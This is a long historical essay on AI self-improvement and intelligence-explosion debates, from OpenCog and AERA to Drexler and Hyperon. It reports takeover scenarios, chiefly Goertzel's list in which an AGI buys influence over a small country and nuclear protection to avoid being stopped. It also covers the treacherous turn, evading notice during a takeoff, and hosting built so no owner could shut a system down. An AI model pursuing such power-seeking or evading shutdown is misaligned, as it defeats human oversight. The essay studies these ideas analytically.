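Readers raised other objections in a second LessWrong thread, *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. One pointed out that the computation needed for some chip design problems may grow exponentially with their size. If each extra component doubled the work, a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only about ten more components in the same time, so faster chips would help less and less in designing the next ones. The same reader had become less sure that this was a serious barrier, and engineers can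 often settle for a good approximate solution. Another reader objected that an AGI would have to invent the faster chips using only the intelligence it already had. People also do this, and it isn't considered an intelligence explosion. Thousands of copies of the AGI might do it much faster than people, but the argument would then depend on cheap hardware from the start.

### Five years or two months

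Loosemore and Goertzel contrasted an AGI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. The slow case could easily arise if the AGI needed an extremely expensive supercomputer with unusual hardware and its owners were in no hurry. The fast case was more likely if the AGI, like OpenCog, was open-source software that ran on ordinary computers. Doubling its intelligence might then take only more machines and a modest number of code changes.

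Reaching 1,000H would take about ten doublings. At a steady pace, that would be 50 years in the slow case and 20 months in the fast one. Even the fast case is too slow for a hard takeoff unless the doublings get shorter. If each doubling took 0.71 times as long as the one before, as in the simple growth model with r = 2, all ten would take about 16 and a half years in the slow case and less than seven months in the fast one.

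The fast case also assumes that an AGI with twice the hardware is twice as intelligent. Even if that were true, a system that began on 100 computers would need about 100,000 to reach 1,000H by adding hardware alone. The assumption was doubtful for OpenCog, because its searches grew so fast that far more computing power might add only a few steps of reasoning. Extra machines might just run more copies of OpenCog without making any of them more intelligent.

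Open code could also speed up development, because anyone could find improvements and share them. But Loosemore and Goertzel didn't expect a single project to get far ahead, because they thought it unlikely that a lone inventor could outpace larger teams, or that a large team could keep such a difficult project secret.

### Bishop's commentary

In 2012, the essay became a book chapter, Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, with a commentary by Peter Bishop, a professional futurist. Bishop questioned whether an AGI would understand its own design. People don't understand their own intelligence, and they might create an AGI without understanding it either, for example by running a huge neural network at very high speed. Such an AGI might understand itself no better than its makers did.

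This was a good objection in 2012, because the leading AI systems turned out to be neural networks that nobody fully understands. But an AGI of that kind could still improve the code that trains its successor. An AGI based on CogPrime would find it easier to understand its own design, because people wrote and documented its main algorithms.

Bishop also complained, correctly, that Loosemore and Goertzel never defined how fast an explosion has to be. He wrote that the only known case of one intelligence creating another would be humans creating AGI, which will have taken some 50,000 years. But one case is a poor guide to how long the next would take, especially when the designer is so different.

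### Whether designers could keep it slow

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, recommended that an AGI's early self-improvement be fairly slow and closely involve people. They thought it was too early to judge the more extreme ideas about self-improvement, because nobody had experimented with such a process and there might be unknown bottlenecks or unknown ways to speed it up. They called comparisons with nuclear chain reactions "more poetic than scientific".

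Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to have a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs while changing itself, accepting that this might slow its improvement. They also suggested building a community of AGIs with similar values, which could correct any member that started to go wrong. This would work better if the AGIs could read one another's minds, which favours designs that store knowledge explicitly, as OpenCog's did in part. OpenCog's design also included Psynese, a way to translate one OpenCog system's thoughts into the mental language of another, but the team hadn't built it yet. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a community would not protect against a single member that underwent a hard takeoff and changed its values, unless the others could respond in time.

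Open-source code makes this kind of restraint hard to enforce. Anyone could copy OpenCog, remove the motivation to consult people and let the new version improve as fast as it could. Goertzel and Pitt discussed the danger that terrorists might do something similar, but took some comfort that such groups rarely have the necessary technical skill. A company racing its competitors would have the skill and a reason to drop anything that slowed it down.

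In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, that people could probably build an "AI Nanny" without giving it an architecture suited to radical self-modification. This AI would be well above human level and would watch over humanity. If Goertzel was right, a superhuman AI wouldn't necessarily take off, and its architecture would help determine whether it did.

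Muehlhauser doubted that a design could avoid the problem so easily. He accepted the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will want to improve themselves because this makes them better at achieving their goals. Goertzel thought the argument worked only for a population of separate AIs competing for resources. But Muehlhauser's reason doesn't depend on competition, since a lone AI with a difficult goal would also benefit from being more intelligent. A better defence of the AI Nanny is that it might not be able to improve itself even if it wanted to. If it couldn't change its own code, it would first have to find a way to do so or build a successor, and its owners might be able to prevent that.

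The dialogue also narrowed the dispute over the Scary Idea. Goertzel largely agreed with Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon, who had written in a recent paper that there was a good chance vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. He objected when members of the institute went further and said disaster was almost certain. They usually defended this with the premise about random minds, which he considered irrelevant because nobody was planning to build a mind at random. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had never published an argument for the Scary Idea that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him.

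Goertzel estimated that the team had implemented about half of the OpenCog design at that point. He expected the finished system to resemble a childlike "idiot savant" that would still have to learn about the world, other people and itself. On this view, the system would need years of teaching before it could work on its own design, though teaching it might go faster than teaching a child.

### The semi-hard takeoff

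The term "semi-hard takeoff" appears to come from *Semihard Takeoff*, which Goertzel posted on his blog on 24 September 2014. The post says only that the rise would take "a few years". Its five-year figure comes from a separate example of an AGI that starts at toddler level. To get from human level to 1,000H in five years, an AGI would have to double its intelligence every six months on average. That rate is much closer to the 2011 essay's two-month case than to its five-year case.

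Goertzel rejected a five-minute takeoff mainly because he thought somebody would probably notice. A system rewriting itself might order a lot of new hardware, use the network in unusual ways or show strange patterns of memory use. One reader replied that AI systems often run for months while their developers go home and sleep, and that nobody watches a memory display closely. The developers might also want a takeoff and let it continue when they noticed it.

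Goertzel thought a rise over a few years was more likely because an early AGI would still need people. He described how this might work:

1. A human-level AGI makes a fortune on the financial markets by combining its own intelligence with statistical software and economic databases.
2. It uses the money to win over the leaders of a small country. Goertzel's example was Azerbaijan.
3. The country grows rich from trading, software and patents, and builds up its defences, possibly including nuclear weapons.
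4. The AGI pays and educates people to work for it, and continues to do research on its own intelligence.
5. Other countries are unwilling to attack a peaceful nuclear power just for being clever and rich, so the AGI has the time it needs to become superintelligent.

Goertzel added that an AGI might not even have to try, because governments and companies would want to use early AGIs as much as possible and would help improve them in the process. Hall had also thought that an AI would do better to earn money than to work on itself alone, but he concluded that it would improve no faster than the rest of the economy. Goertzel expected the AGI to pull ahead, but he didn't explain in the post why its own research would outpace everyone else's.

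The scenario gives a reason why nobody would stop an AGI. The "few years" are Goertzel's estimate, not a calculation, of how quickly an AGI could work its way into human society and improve with people's help. He didn't derive them from the properties of OpenCog or any other architecture. A decade later he still expected radically superhuman AGI "within a few years" of human-level AGI, as Afifi-Sabet reported in *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*.

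### Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review named after Bostrom's book, agreed with Bostrom that the gap between human-level AGI and superintelligence would probably be years rather than decades. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI for 2029 and a technological Singularity, a transformation of the world by superhuman technology, for 2045, 16 years later. Goertzel expected the gap to be "significantly less than 16 years". He also agreed with Bostrom that self-improving machines were a very likely route to superintelligence, and that an AGI free to modify itself would probably end up with different goals from its original ones.

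Goertzel was much less convinced that this would kill everyone. He accused Bostrom of proving that a disaster was possible and then writing as if it were likely. In Bostrom's account of a fast takeoff, for example, the "game is already lost" before anyone notices anything unusual. Goertzel pointed out that a fast takeoff could also go very well for humans, or that the AGI might leave. That is true, but a fast takeoff would still give people less time to correct mistakes.

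Goertzel and Bostrom also disagreed about what kind of system would improve fastest. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to protect its original goals. Goertzel asked readers to imagine two AGIs, one that can create any successor and another that can only create successors with its own identity. The first has more designs to choose from, so it would probably win a contest to become more powerful. By the same reasoning, a Gödel machine, which has to prove that each change serves its current goal, would lose to a system that tries whatever seems to work. This makes Goertzel's optimism harder to defend, because if the AGIs that do the least to preserve their goals improve fastest, they may also be the quickest to lose the human-friendly values their teachers gave them. He thought values learned through long contact with people would develop in a good direction even as they changed, but he called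 this an intuition he couldn't prove.

Bostrom had also warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. Goertzel suggested experimenting on AIs below human level to find out when such turns happen. This repeats the toddler plan and has a similar weakness. Bostrom's theory predicts that a weak AI will behave well, so good behaviour in these experiments can't rule out a later turn. The experiments could still be useful if some weak AIs turned too early and were detected.

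Bostrom proposed that a small, tightly controlled international project should develop superintelligence. Goertzel preferred open development, which he thought would produce several AGIs in different places that would have to coordinate. Neither approach was leading the field in 2015. According to Goertzel, Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were driving AI progress, and OpenCog was "something of a maverick attempt" to move the centre of AGI development away from them.

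## 2012 to 2022: Self-modifying architectures are tested and deep learning overtakes them

Goertzel expected OpenCog to redesign itself only after it had reached roughly human level. A European team led by Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University instead built a small system that rewrote parts of itself from the start. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson et al., 2013) describes this system, AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), and reports a test of whether it could learn to conduct an interview by watching people. Schmidhuber, who had proposed the Gödel machine ten years earlier, was on the team.

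### How AERA rewrites itself

AERA stores its knowledge as small programs called models. Each model links a pattern of events to another pattern that follows from it. One model might link moving a hand that holds a cube to a change in the cube's position. AERA can run this model forwards to predict where the cube will go. If the goal is to move the cube, AERA can run the model backwards to produce the sub-goal of moving the hand that holds it. A plan is a chain of such steps, ending in a command that the system can carry out.

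Programmers give AERA a "seed", which contains a few goals, some basic commands and a handful of starting models. AERA writes the rest while it runs:

1. It constantly makes predictions and checks them against what happens.
2. When a prediction fails, or the system reaches a goal unexpectedly, it looks back through its record of recent events for possible causes.
3. It writes a new model for each candidate, on the rough assumption that whatever came before an event may have caused it. It replaces specific details with variables, so that a model about one cube can apply to others.
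4. It scores each model by its record. The reliability of a model is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions plus one.
5. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, its predictions no longer affect anything, but AERA continues to check them in case the model recovers. Below a lower threshold, AERA deletes it.

The "plus one" in step 4 protects the system from bad new models by limiting their influence until they have been right repeatedly. A model that has been right once out of once has a reliability of only 0.5, while one that has been right nine times out of nine has 0.9. AERA also multiplies the reliabilities along a chain of models, so a plan that relies on two new models scores at most 0.25.

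AERA also learns when a model applies. Suppose its goal is to reach Reykjavik University and its model predicts that any bus goes there. Two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates do go there, but a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 don't. AERA uses the two successes to write a condition that requires a yellow number 19 bus and ignores the licence plate. It uses the failures to write competing conditions, and further experience determines which conditions it keeps.

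These conditions are a simple kind of self-knowledge. AERA records each run of a model and treats the record as an input, like sensory data, so it can write models about when its other models succeed. It also records missed deadlines and cancelled tasks, from which it could learn to manage its own workload, for example by deleting weak models sooner. Nivel and colleagues built this last ability but didn't use it in their experiments.

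AERA avoids the Gödel machine's main difficulty, which is finding a proof that a change will help. It makes many tiny changes and removes the ones that experience shows to be bad. Nivel and colleagues argued that this made finding improvements trivial by comparison, though they acknowledged the changes could be useless if the environment was too deceptive. This part of AERA still looks sound, since later self-improving systems also mostly judge changes by their results.

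### Learning to conduct an interview

The main experiment was a mock television interview about recycling. Two developers of the system talked through a kind of video call in which each saw the other as an animated figure. A virtual table between the figures held objects such as a glass bottle, an aluminium can and a newspaper. The interviewee answered the interviewer's questions about what the objects were made of and how people could recycle them.

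Motion sensors tracked the speakers' heads and arms. Standard Microsoft software transcribed their speech, and another program measured pitch and pauses. AERA received this data in real time. Nivel and colleagues don't specify the computer AERA ran on, so it is hard to judge how much computing power the learning required.

The seed specified how AERA could move a hand, grasp, release and point, and which kinds of data to expect. It also supplied goals, such as getting the other person to speak, but no grammar. The speakers used about 100 words, and the speech software ignored all others because it made too many mistakes without this restriction.

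The team first tried a simpler task, in which the interviewer asked the interviewee to move coloured blocks and balls around the table.

| | Moving objects | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | about a dozen words | 100 words |
| Time spent watching | about 2.5 minutes | about 20 hours |
| Turns observed | about 17 | about 8,000 |
| Length of test | about 10 minutes | about 15 minutes |
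| Errors found afterwards | 0 | 0 |

AERA then replaced one of the people and could play either role. It asked and answered questions in correct sentences, took turns, and pointed at objects at the right moments. It had seen an interviewer interrupt when time was running out, but had never seen someone give long answers early in an interview. When a person deliberately did this, AERA predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted, which a system that only replayed recorded behaviour could not have done.

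These results are impressive for a system that started with no grammar, but the test was narrow. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues reported in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (2014) that AERA's partners were the same people it had watched. Those people's questions and answers were always correct and consistent, and the team noted that AERA would otherwise have needed well over 20 hours. Nobody tested the system with strangers or on another subject. The project's website, OpenAERA, has videos of the interviews.

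The move from blocks to recycling also raises doubts about scale. The vocabulary grew about eightfold, but the observation time grew about 480-fold. Nivel and colleagues attributed the longer observation time to the much larger number of ways to combine words in long sentences. Ordinary conversation has far more combinations still. Two different tasks aren't enough to establish a trend, however, and the team wrote that it was too early to say whether the approach would scale.

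### What improved and what stayed the same

AERA learned which events lead to others, how to use this knowledge to reach its goals, and which information to spend its limited processing time on. These gains could reinforce one another to some extent, because better predictions directed its attention to events it could learn more from.

AERA could not change its executive, the program that ran the models, scheduled the work and wrote new models. It had to build its models from simple linear equations and could not invent new kinds of formula. The team also fixed its basic goals because they didn't want it to escape the limits they had set. For these reasons, they called its self-improvement "bounded".

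AERA looked for causes in the same way after 20 hours as it had in the first minute. It learned only when something unexpected happened, had trouble with causes it couldn't observe, and did not design experiments. The tests measured how well it performed after watching, not whether it had become faster at learning. Similarly, OpenCog could learn new skills but not replace its learning algorithms.

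*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, distinguishes between improving at a single task, making lasting improvements to a system, and recursive self-improvement. AERA clearly made lasting improvements, but its recursion was weak, and nothing in the experiments suggests its progress would have accelerated.

Three of the team, Bas Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, developed the idea further in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). They complained that most research on self-improvement started with a proposed change and asked whether an AI could prove it was good, without explaining where the proposal came from. They favoured systems that grow through experience, as AERA did, and argued that people should teach such a system and test how well it understands what it has learned. The paper mainly set out a research programme, and its reliance on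 teaching would probably limit how fast a system could grow.

NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), designed by the computer scientist Pei Wang, has much the same philosophy. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and limited resources. NARS therefore treats no belief as certain. It gives each one a truth value based on the evidence so far, and spends its limited time on the questions that seem most important. Nivel and colleagues thought that NARS was better than AERA at some kinds of reasoning, such as analogy, but that its weaker treatment of time made it harder to use in live situations. NARS can change its beliefs and priorities, but not the rules of its logic, which Wang designed. Research on it has continued. *Narrow and general intelligence* (2026), a collection of papers, includes a study by Robert Johansson that uses NARS to model how people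 learn to relate things to one another.

### Which limits on self-improvement are proved

While AERA's limits came from one particular design, Yampolskiy surveyed limits that might apply to any self-improving software. He wrote in 2015 that no working example of recursive self-improvement was known. The survey includes both mathematical theorems and conjectures, which deserve very different weight.

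The proved limits are real, but none of them rules out a hard takeoff:

| Limit | What it rules out | Why a takeoff could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of computation | Unlimited computing with finite matter and energy | Existing computers are very far from these limits |
| Perfect solutions | Playing a fully solved game, such as draughts, better than perfectly | Few important problems have perfect solutions that anyone knows |
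| Rice's theorem | A test that can tell, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a certain way | An AI needs to test only the programs it actually considers |
| Löb's theorem | A consistent logical system that proves its own reliability | An AI can rely on experiments, as AERA did |

A less familiar result, by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, seems more serious. Suppose a program rewrites itself repeatedly without any outside information. Anyone can recreate version n from just the original program and the number n, because running the original for long enough produces every later version. Writing down n takes about log₂(n) bits. After a million rewrites, the program therefore contains at most about 20 bits more information than it did at the start, apart from a small constant.

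Yampolskiy inferred from Mahoney's result that self-improvement could add very little knowledge, but the result concerns the length of a program's shortest description, which is a poor measure of ability. The rules of Go and a learning program fit into a short description, yet AlphaGo Zero used them to become much better than any human. Its additional skill came from computation, which description length doesn't measure. The result also doesn't apply to an AI that learns from books, experiments or users.

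Yampolskiy also sketched a proof that self-improvement is impossible. He argued that if a program can turn itself into one that solves a problem, it could already solve that problem, so it hasn't improved. But a system that could eventually solve a problem may not be able to solve it now, just as a child who will one day learn calculus doesn't know it yet. A takeoff is about how quickly a system gets from what it can do now to what it could eventually do.

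The conjectures are harder to dismiss because they concern practical obstacles:

- **Errors may build up.** A small bug can do no visible harm in one version but combine with others later. Eventually the system might misjudge its own successors. Regular tests would catch some of these errors, but the tests might contain errors too.
- **A system may be too complex to understand itself.** A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and an AI might become harder to understand faster than it becomes more intelligent. Yampolskiy called this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. But people have greatly improved neural networks without fully understanding them, so complete self-understanding isn't necessary.
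- **Improvement may be hard to recognise.** Apart from the trade-offs between tasks, it is hard to test a system that is more intelligent than the tester. This matters less in fields such as programming, where checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

Yampolskiy conjectured that self-improving systems would all end up with the same design, whatever they started with, because each would look for the smallest program with the highest possible intelligence. He accepted that this might not happen if intelligence has no upper limit or if several designs are equally good. If he is right, the starting architecture affects whether a takeoff begins and how fast it goes, but not the final design.

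### How deep learning changed the question

While Nivel's team was testing AERA, most AI research was moving to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In 2012 such a network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By 2022 the chatbot ChatGPT could discuss almost any subject. Language models needed far more text than AERA received in 20 hours, but the same training method worked for recycling, law and computer programming, a range of subjects that no self-modifying architecture came close to covering.

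Deep learning also separated learning from use. AERA changed itself while acting, but developers normally train a neural network and then release it with fixed weights. An AI can therefore improve such a system by working on the training program, data or tests for its successor.

AI systems also improved rapidly with human-designed learning methods. AlphaGo Zero, for example, went from random play to far above human level in three days. Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, wrote that he would now ask more broadly about "capability gain", or how an AI's power grows with more resources and further optimisation, with recursive self-improvement as only one part of the answer.

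This weakened the case for special self-improving architectures, since more computing power or a better training method might be enough to cause a fast rise in ability.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on intelligence and its environment

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His main objection was that a mind is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone would achieve much less than supporters of the idea expected.

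Yudkowsky answered passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He tried to prove only that Chollet's arguments didn't rule out an explosion, not that one would happen.

Chollet claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. On this view, human intelligence is specialized for human life, just as an octopus's is for the life of an octopus.

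Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds where the past tells you nothing about the future. In the real world, some methods work much more widely than others. He illustrated this with a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Another method, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from earlier flips:

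probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (total flips so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about 67%. If the true chance is 73%, the estimate will get close to that after a few hundred flips, and the rule will do equally well with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. So it is more general than the fixed guess. It still can't detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a human would soon spot. Generality comes in degrees, and an AI could be more general than a human without being good at every conceivable problem.

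Chollet also doubted that a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive for more than a few days, because human brains are built to expect hands, a mouth and a moving head. Yudkowsky answered that people can learn to drive cars and fly planes, which they did not evolve to do. He added that people could also write a learning program to control the octopus's arms, which would be closer to what a self-improving AI might do.

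Chollet's best evidence was that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to the visual cortex, which doesn't develop well without light, even though the environment doesn't contain everything needed for sight. Light was always present as the brain evolved, so there was no selection for a visual cortex that could develop without it. Similarly, the human brain may depend on culture because every normal child has some. A different kind of mind might need less, and Yudkowsky again cited AlphaGo Zero as an example.

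Go is an unusually easy case, but Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim of impossibility. An AI can depend on its environment and still improve very quickly, as long as the environment contains enough to learn from.

By 2026 each of them had proved partly right. Chollet had described AI systems in 2017 as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, which was fair then but doesn't fit language models that can translate, write software and do mathematics. But these models learned much of what they know from human culture, as Chollet would have expected. This dependence didn't force them to learn at a human pace, because their makers gave them centuries of writing within months. That dependence may matter more from now on, because the results of future experiments aren't in any existing text. Chollet's argument is therefore more convincing as a reason a takeoff might slow down than as proof that it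 can't happen.

### Drexler's alternative to an AI that rewrites itself

The engineer Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion was to automate AI research, one task at a time. He thought it was a mistake to look for a single seed AI, which Chollet and Yudkowsky were still discussing.

The core of the argument is short:

1. If AI continues to advance, it will be able to automate more and more human tasks.
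2. The tasks involved in AI research are human tasks.
3. AI will therefore automate more and more of AI research.
4. This will speed up AI progress, which will make it possible to automate further tasks.

Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, creating tests and designing chips. None of them requires an AI that can do everything. Different systems, which he called services, could do these jobs, and people could connect the systems. The collection would improve even if no single system changed itself.

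He also thought that a self-rewriting agent would be harder to build. It would need the same research skills, which would be no simpler inside a single agent, and its designers would have to fit them into one tightly connected system that could run itself. By the time anyone could build the agent, the separate services would already be doing advanced AI research, so the agent would be a product of that research rather than its cause.

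Translation shows how this separation would work. An excellent translation system might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but it doesn't need to know how to build a better translation system. A separate development service can do that, using far more computing power and the combined experience of all the copies in use. Each new version can then be tested before release.

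Drexler could point to early examples, since by 2017 researchers had used AI to search for better neural network designs and training algorithms. People still had to decide what the programs should search through, and he expected human insight to remain necessary for some time. But he warned that people waiting for a self-rewriting agent might not notice that the feedback loop had already started.

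The argument says little about speed. As with experiments that nothing can speed up, the slowest part of the work sets the pace, so the last tasks to be automated may matter most. Suppose that AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace:

| Share of research work automated | Fastest possible progress, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
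| 99% | 100 times |

Automating half of the work only doubles the pace, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten. These figures assume that the automated work takes no time, so the real speedups would be smaller. But gradual automation could still produce a sudden acceleration near the end, so Drexler's route is compatible with either a hard or a soft takeoff.

One objection is that separate services still need something to coordinate them. Someone has to choose a promising research question, notice that an experiment has failed for an interesting reason, and change the plan. If people do this work, their speed will limit progress. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to hand over the coordination to an AI with broad abilities, which starts to resemble the kind of agent Drexler thought unnecessary. He expected people to closely guide how AI is used in the world,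 but also wrote that basic research could be fast and effective with relatively little human guidance.

Drexler's idea held up best of those from this period. By 2026, people mainly expected AI to improve itself through automated AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, lists systems that conduct AI research alongside others that revise their answers, train on data they produced or rewrite their own code, and warns that these differ enormously in ambition and risk. Drexler was also right that an AI could contribute to this improvement by building its successors, without changing itself while it runs.

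He was less accurate about the form of the research systems. He expected many specialised services, but companies came to rely heavily on general-purpose language models that work as agents. The same model may propose an experiment, write the code and interpret the results. Much of the specialisation is now in the scaffold around each copy of the model.

Drexler's argument has mixed implications for a project like OpenCog. It supports combining many methods, and each of his services would be useful before the others existed, so developers wouldn't have to finish a whole mind before seeing any benefit. But it also removes much of the advantage of an architecture that can inspect and rewrite itself, because any system that is good enough at AI research can take part in the feedback loop, even without access to its own inner workings.

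## 2021 to 2026: Hyperon and its planned route to self-modification

If Drexler was right, an AI doesn't need to see its own inner workings to help build a better one. OpenCog's developers still made self-inspection central to Hyperon, the redesign they began to consider around 2020. They wanted a system that would start with human-written methods and one day be able to replace all of them. They also had more ordinary problems to fix. OpenCog Classic, as they now called the old system, was slow and hard to use, and Goertzel admitted in his 2023 paper with colleagues on Hyperon that the project had "pretty much failed" to build a large community of developers.

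### Rules that rewrite rules

Hyperon's developers created a new language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of the Atomspace. A fact about cats, a rule of logic and a procedure for stacking blocks all have the same form, and a program can search for any of them and change it. Alexey Potapov, who had earlier connected PLN to neural network software, explained that if the team had built Hyperon as a library in an ordinary language such as Python, the system couldn't have reasoned about its own code, because Python code isn't knowledge in the Atomspace.

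MeTTa works mainly by matching patterns. The pattern `($x is a robot)` matches the entry `(Sophia is a robot)` and sets the variable `$x` to `Sophia`. An entry that begins with an equals sign is a rule for replacing one expression with another. This small example, in simplified MeTTa, contains a rule that rewrites another rule:

```
(= (start-from) newest-fact)

(= (change-habit $better)
   (match &self (= (start-from) $old)
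      (replace (= (start-from) $old)
               (= (start-from) $better))))

! (change-habit most-useful-fact)
```

1. The first rule sets a habit of reasoning. When a program evaluates `(start-from)`, it gets `newest-fact`, so it begins with the newest fact it has.
2. The second rule, `change-habit`, looks for the first one in `&self`, which is the Atomspace that holds the program. It stores whatever stands on the right of that rule as `$old`.
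3. It then swaps the old rule for a new one. (`replace` is shorthand for MeTTa's functions for removing and adding entries.)
4. The exclamation mark runs the last line at once. From then on, `(start-from)` gives `most-useful-fact`.

Because `change-habit` is also an entry in the Atomspace, another rule could rewrite it. Unlike OpenCog Classic, a Hyperon system could also change PLN's truth-value formulas, as long as they were written in MeTTa.

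However, the example doesn't show that starting from the most useful fact is an improvement. MeTTa makes it easy to change a program, but good changes may be as hard to find as they were for Lenat, who started with Lisp, which also lets programs edit programs. MeTTa's flexibility might even make the search harder. Adam Vandervorst, one of the developers, took a rule that gives the next whole number, `(= (succ $x) (S $x))`, and renamed its parts to get `(If (Has $money) (make $money))`. With suitable renaming rules in the Atomspace, the second version does the same thing, but its meaning is no longer obvious. A system trying to improve it would first have to work out what it was for.

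Small changes can also break code elsewhere. Vandervorst described a developer who had used a comma to mean a pair. Then someone changed the matching function to give commas a special meaning in searches, and the developer's program stopped working.

The matching function is also a "grounded" atom, a wrapper around code in another language. MeTTa programs can use grounded atoms for anything from decimal numbers to a whole neural network, but they can't inspect what is inside them. So although Hyperon can change much more of itself than OpenCog Classic could, it can't change everything. An AI that was good at programming could still edit the rest from outside, as a human developer would, but it could do the same to software written without MeTTa.

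### A larger memory, with language models attached

Hyperon's other big change is a distributed Atomspace, which spreads one memory over many computers. André Luiz de Senna, who led this work, wanted to keep the most relevant knowledge in fast memory close to the program and the rest on other machines. Ordinary databases often keep recently used data, or data stored nearby, in fast memory, but this works badly for an Atomspace. De Senna's design lets developers use patterns to specify which Atoms to keep close.

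By 2023, his team had tested a prototype with 300 million Atoms on five servers. He called the response times "encouraging" but gave no figures. Potapov thought that the Atomspace would have to hold at least as much information as language models are trained on, which even then meant trillions of words. An Atom can express more than a word, but 300 million Atoms still fell far short of that.

The developers also planned to run Hyperon over decentralised networks of machines with many different owners. It could then use spare home computers or old cryptocurrency-mining centres. That would give a growing AI more hardware and would make a takeoff harder to stop, because no single owner could switch the system off. But the network software handled only about 1,000 transactions a second on each processor, so it would suit occasional messages between agents better than the constant searches inside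 one mind.

In this design, a language model is one component among many. Hyperon can wrap a model so that the rest of the system can query it much as it queries the Atomspace. Goertzel and colleagues expected the model to supply common sense and translate English into logic, PLN to handle long chains of reasoning, and an algebra program to do the calculations.

They gave examples of problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve in 2023. One was to find all sequences of more than two primes in which each number is 10 more than the last. One of any three consecutive numbers in such a sequence is divisible by 3, so it must be 3 itself, and the only such sequence is 3, 13, 23. They thought language models were likely to get confused whenever a problem required several steps combined in a non-obvious way.

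That was a reasonable description of language models in 2023, but it no longer fits the best ones. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate published by Shapira, Goertzel himself noted how good these models had become at mathematics, programming and engineering. He now thought their main weaknesses were poor memory, little creativity, a weak connection to reality, and an inability to keep learning after training. These may be real gaps, but exact multi-step reasoning had been one of the clearest reasons to add PLN to a language model, and the models improved at it without PLN.

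### The self-improvement cycle

The 2023 paper describes how Hyperon might begin to improve itself. PLN and Hyperon's other methods all read from the Atomspace and write their results back to it, so they can work on a record of the system's own thinking as they would on any other data. Goertzel and colleagues called it plausible that a little self-understanding would make the system slightly more intelligent, which would help it understand itself a little better, and so on. They didn't estimate how much each round of this cycle would add or whether the gains would shrink, which determines whether such a cycle speeds up or dies out.

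The most concrete version concerns PLN's old problem of choosing which deductions to make. The system would learn from its own record:

1. It solves some simple problems and stores every step, including the failures.
2. It looks for series of steps that worked well in particular situations.
3. It reasons about these patterns to find general principles behind them.
4. It uses what it has learned to choose its steps on slightly harder problems, and repeats the process.

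Suppose PLN has 20 options at each step and can check 1,000 arguments a second. It can try every five-step argument in under an hour, but every ten-step argument would take more than 300 years. Suppose it then learns from the successful five-step arguments that only four of the 20 options are worth trying in any given situation. It can now search every remaining ten-step argument in about 17 minutes, whereas faster computers alone would let it search only a few steps further.

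This works only if long arguments resemble short ones. If the ten-step argument needs one of the 16 options the system has learned to ignore, the system will never find that argument. Goertzel and colleagues thought the method was simple in principle but would need a lot of data and computing power.

Nil Geisweiller, the lead developer of PLN, wanted to use the same method for self-modification. When he first heard about Goertzel's design in 2008, he called it essentially an approximate Gödel machine. A Gödel machine must prove that a change will help, and such proofs are extremely hard to find, so Geisweiller proposed that the system learn from its past inferences which steps lead to them.

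He also described the main difficulty. To learn what separates success from failure, the system must succeed at least once, and a system that has never proved a rewrite useful has no successes to study. He suggested two ways round this:

- **Start with tiny rewrites.** The system might find a proof that a small adjustment to one parameter is worthwhile, then build up a collection of harder and harder proofs.
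- **Learn from other problems.** Some good habits of reasoning may be so general that the system can learn them from ordinary tasks and then apply them to itself.

The second idea matters more for a takeoff. If it worked well, the system would get practice at improving itself from all of its experience. Geisweiller reported no experiment that tested this idea, and wrote that the extent to which it is true "remains to be seen". Language models are an encouraging precedent, because they learned to program mostly from ordinary software and can now write AI software. But they learn in a very different way from PLN.

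### GOLEM

Goertzel's GOLEM design, from 2014, doesn't need proofs. A base program acts in the world, and a separate optimiser tries to improve it:

1. The optimiser searches for versions of the base program that would achieve the system's high-level goals better.
2. It tests a promising version before installing it.
3. If the new version doesn't work, the system can roll back to the old one.

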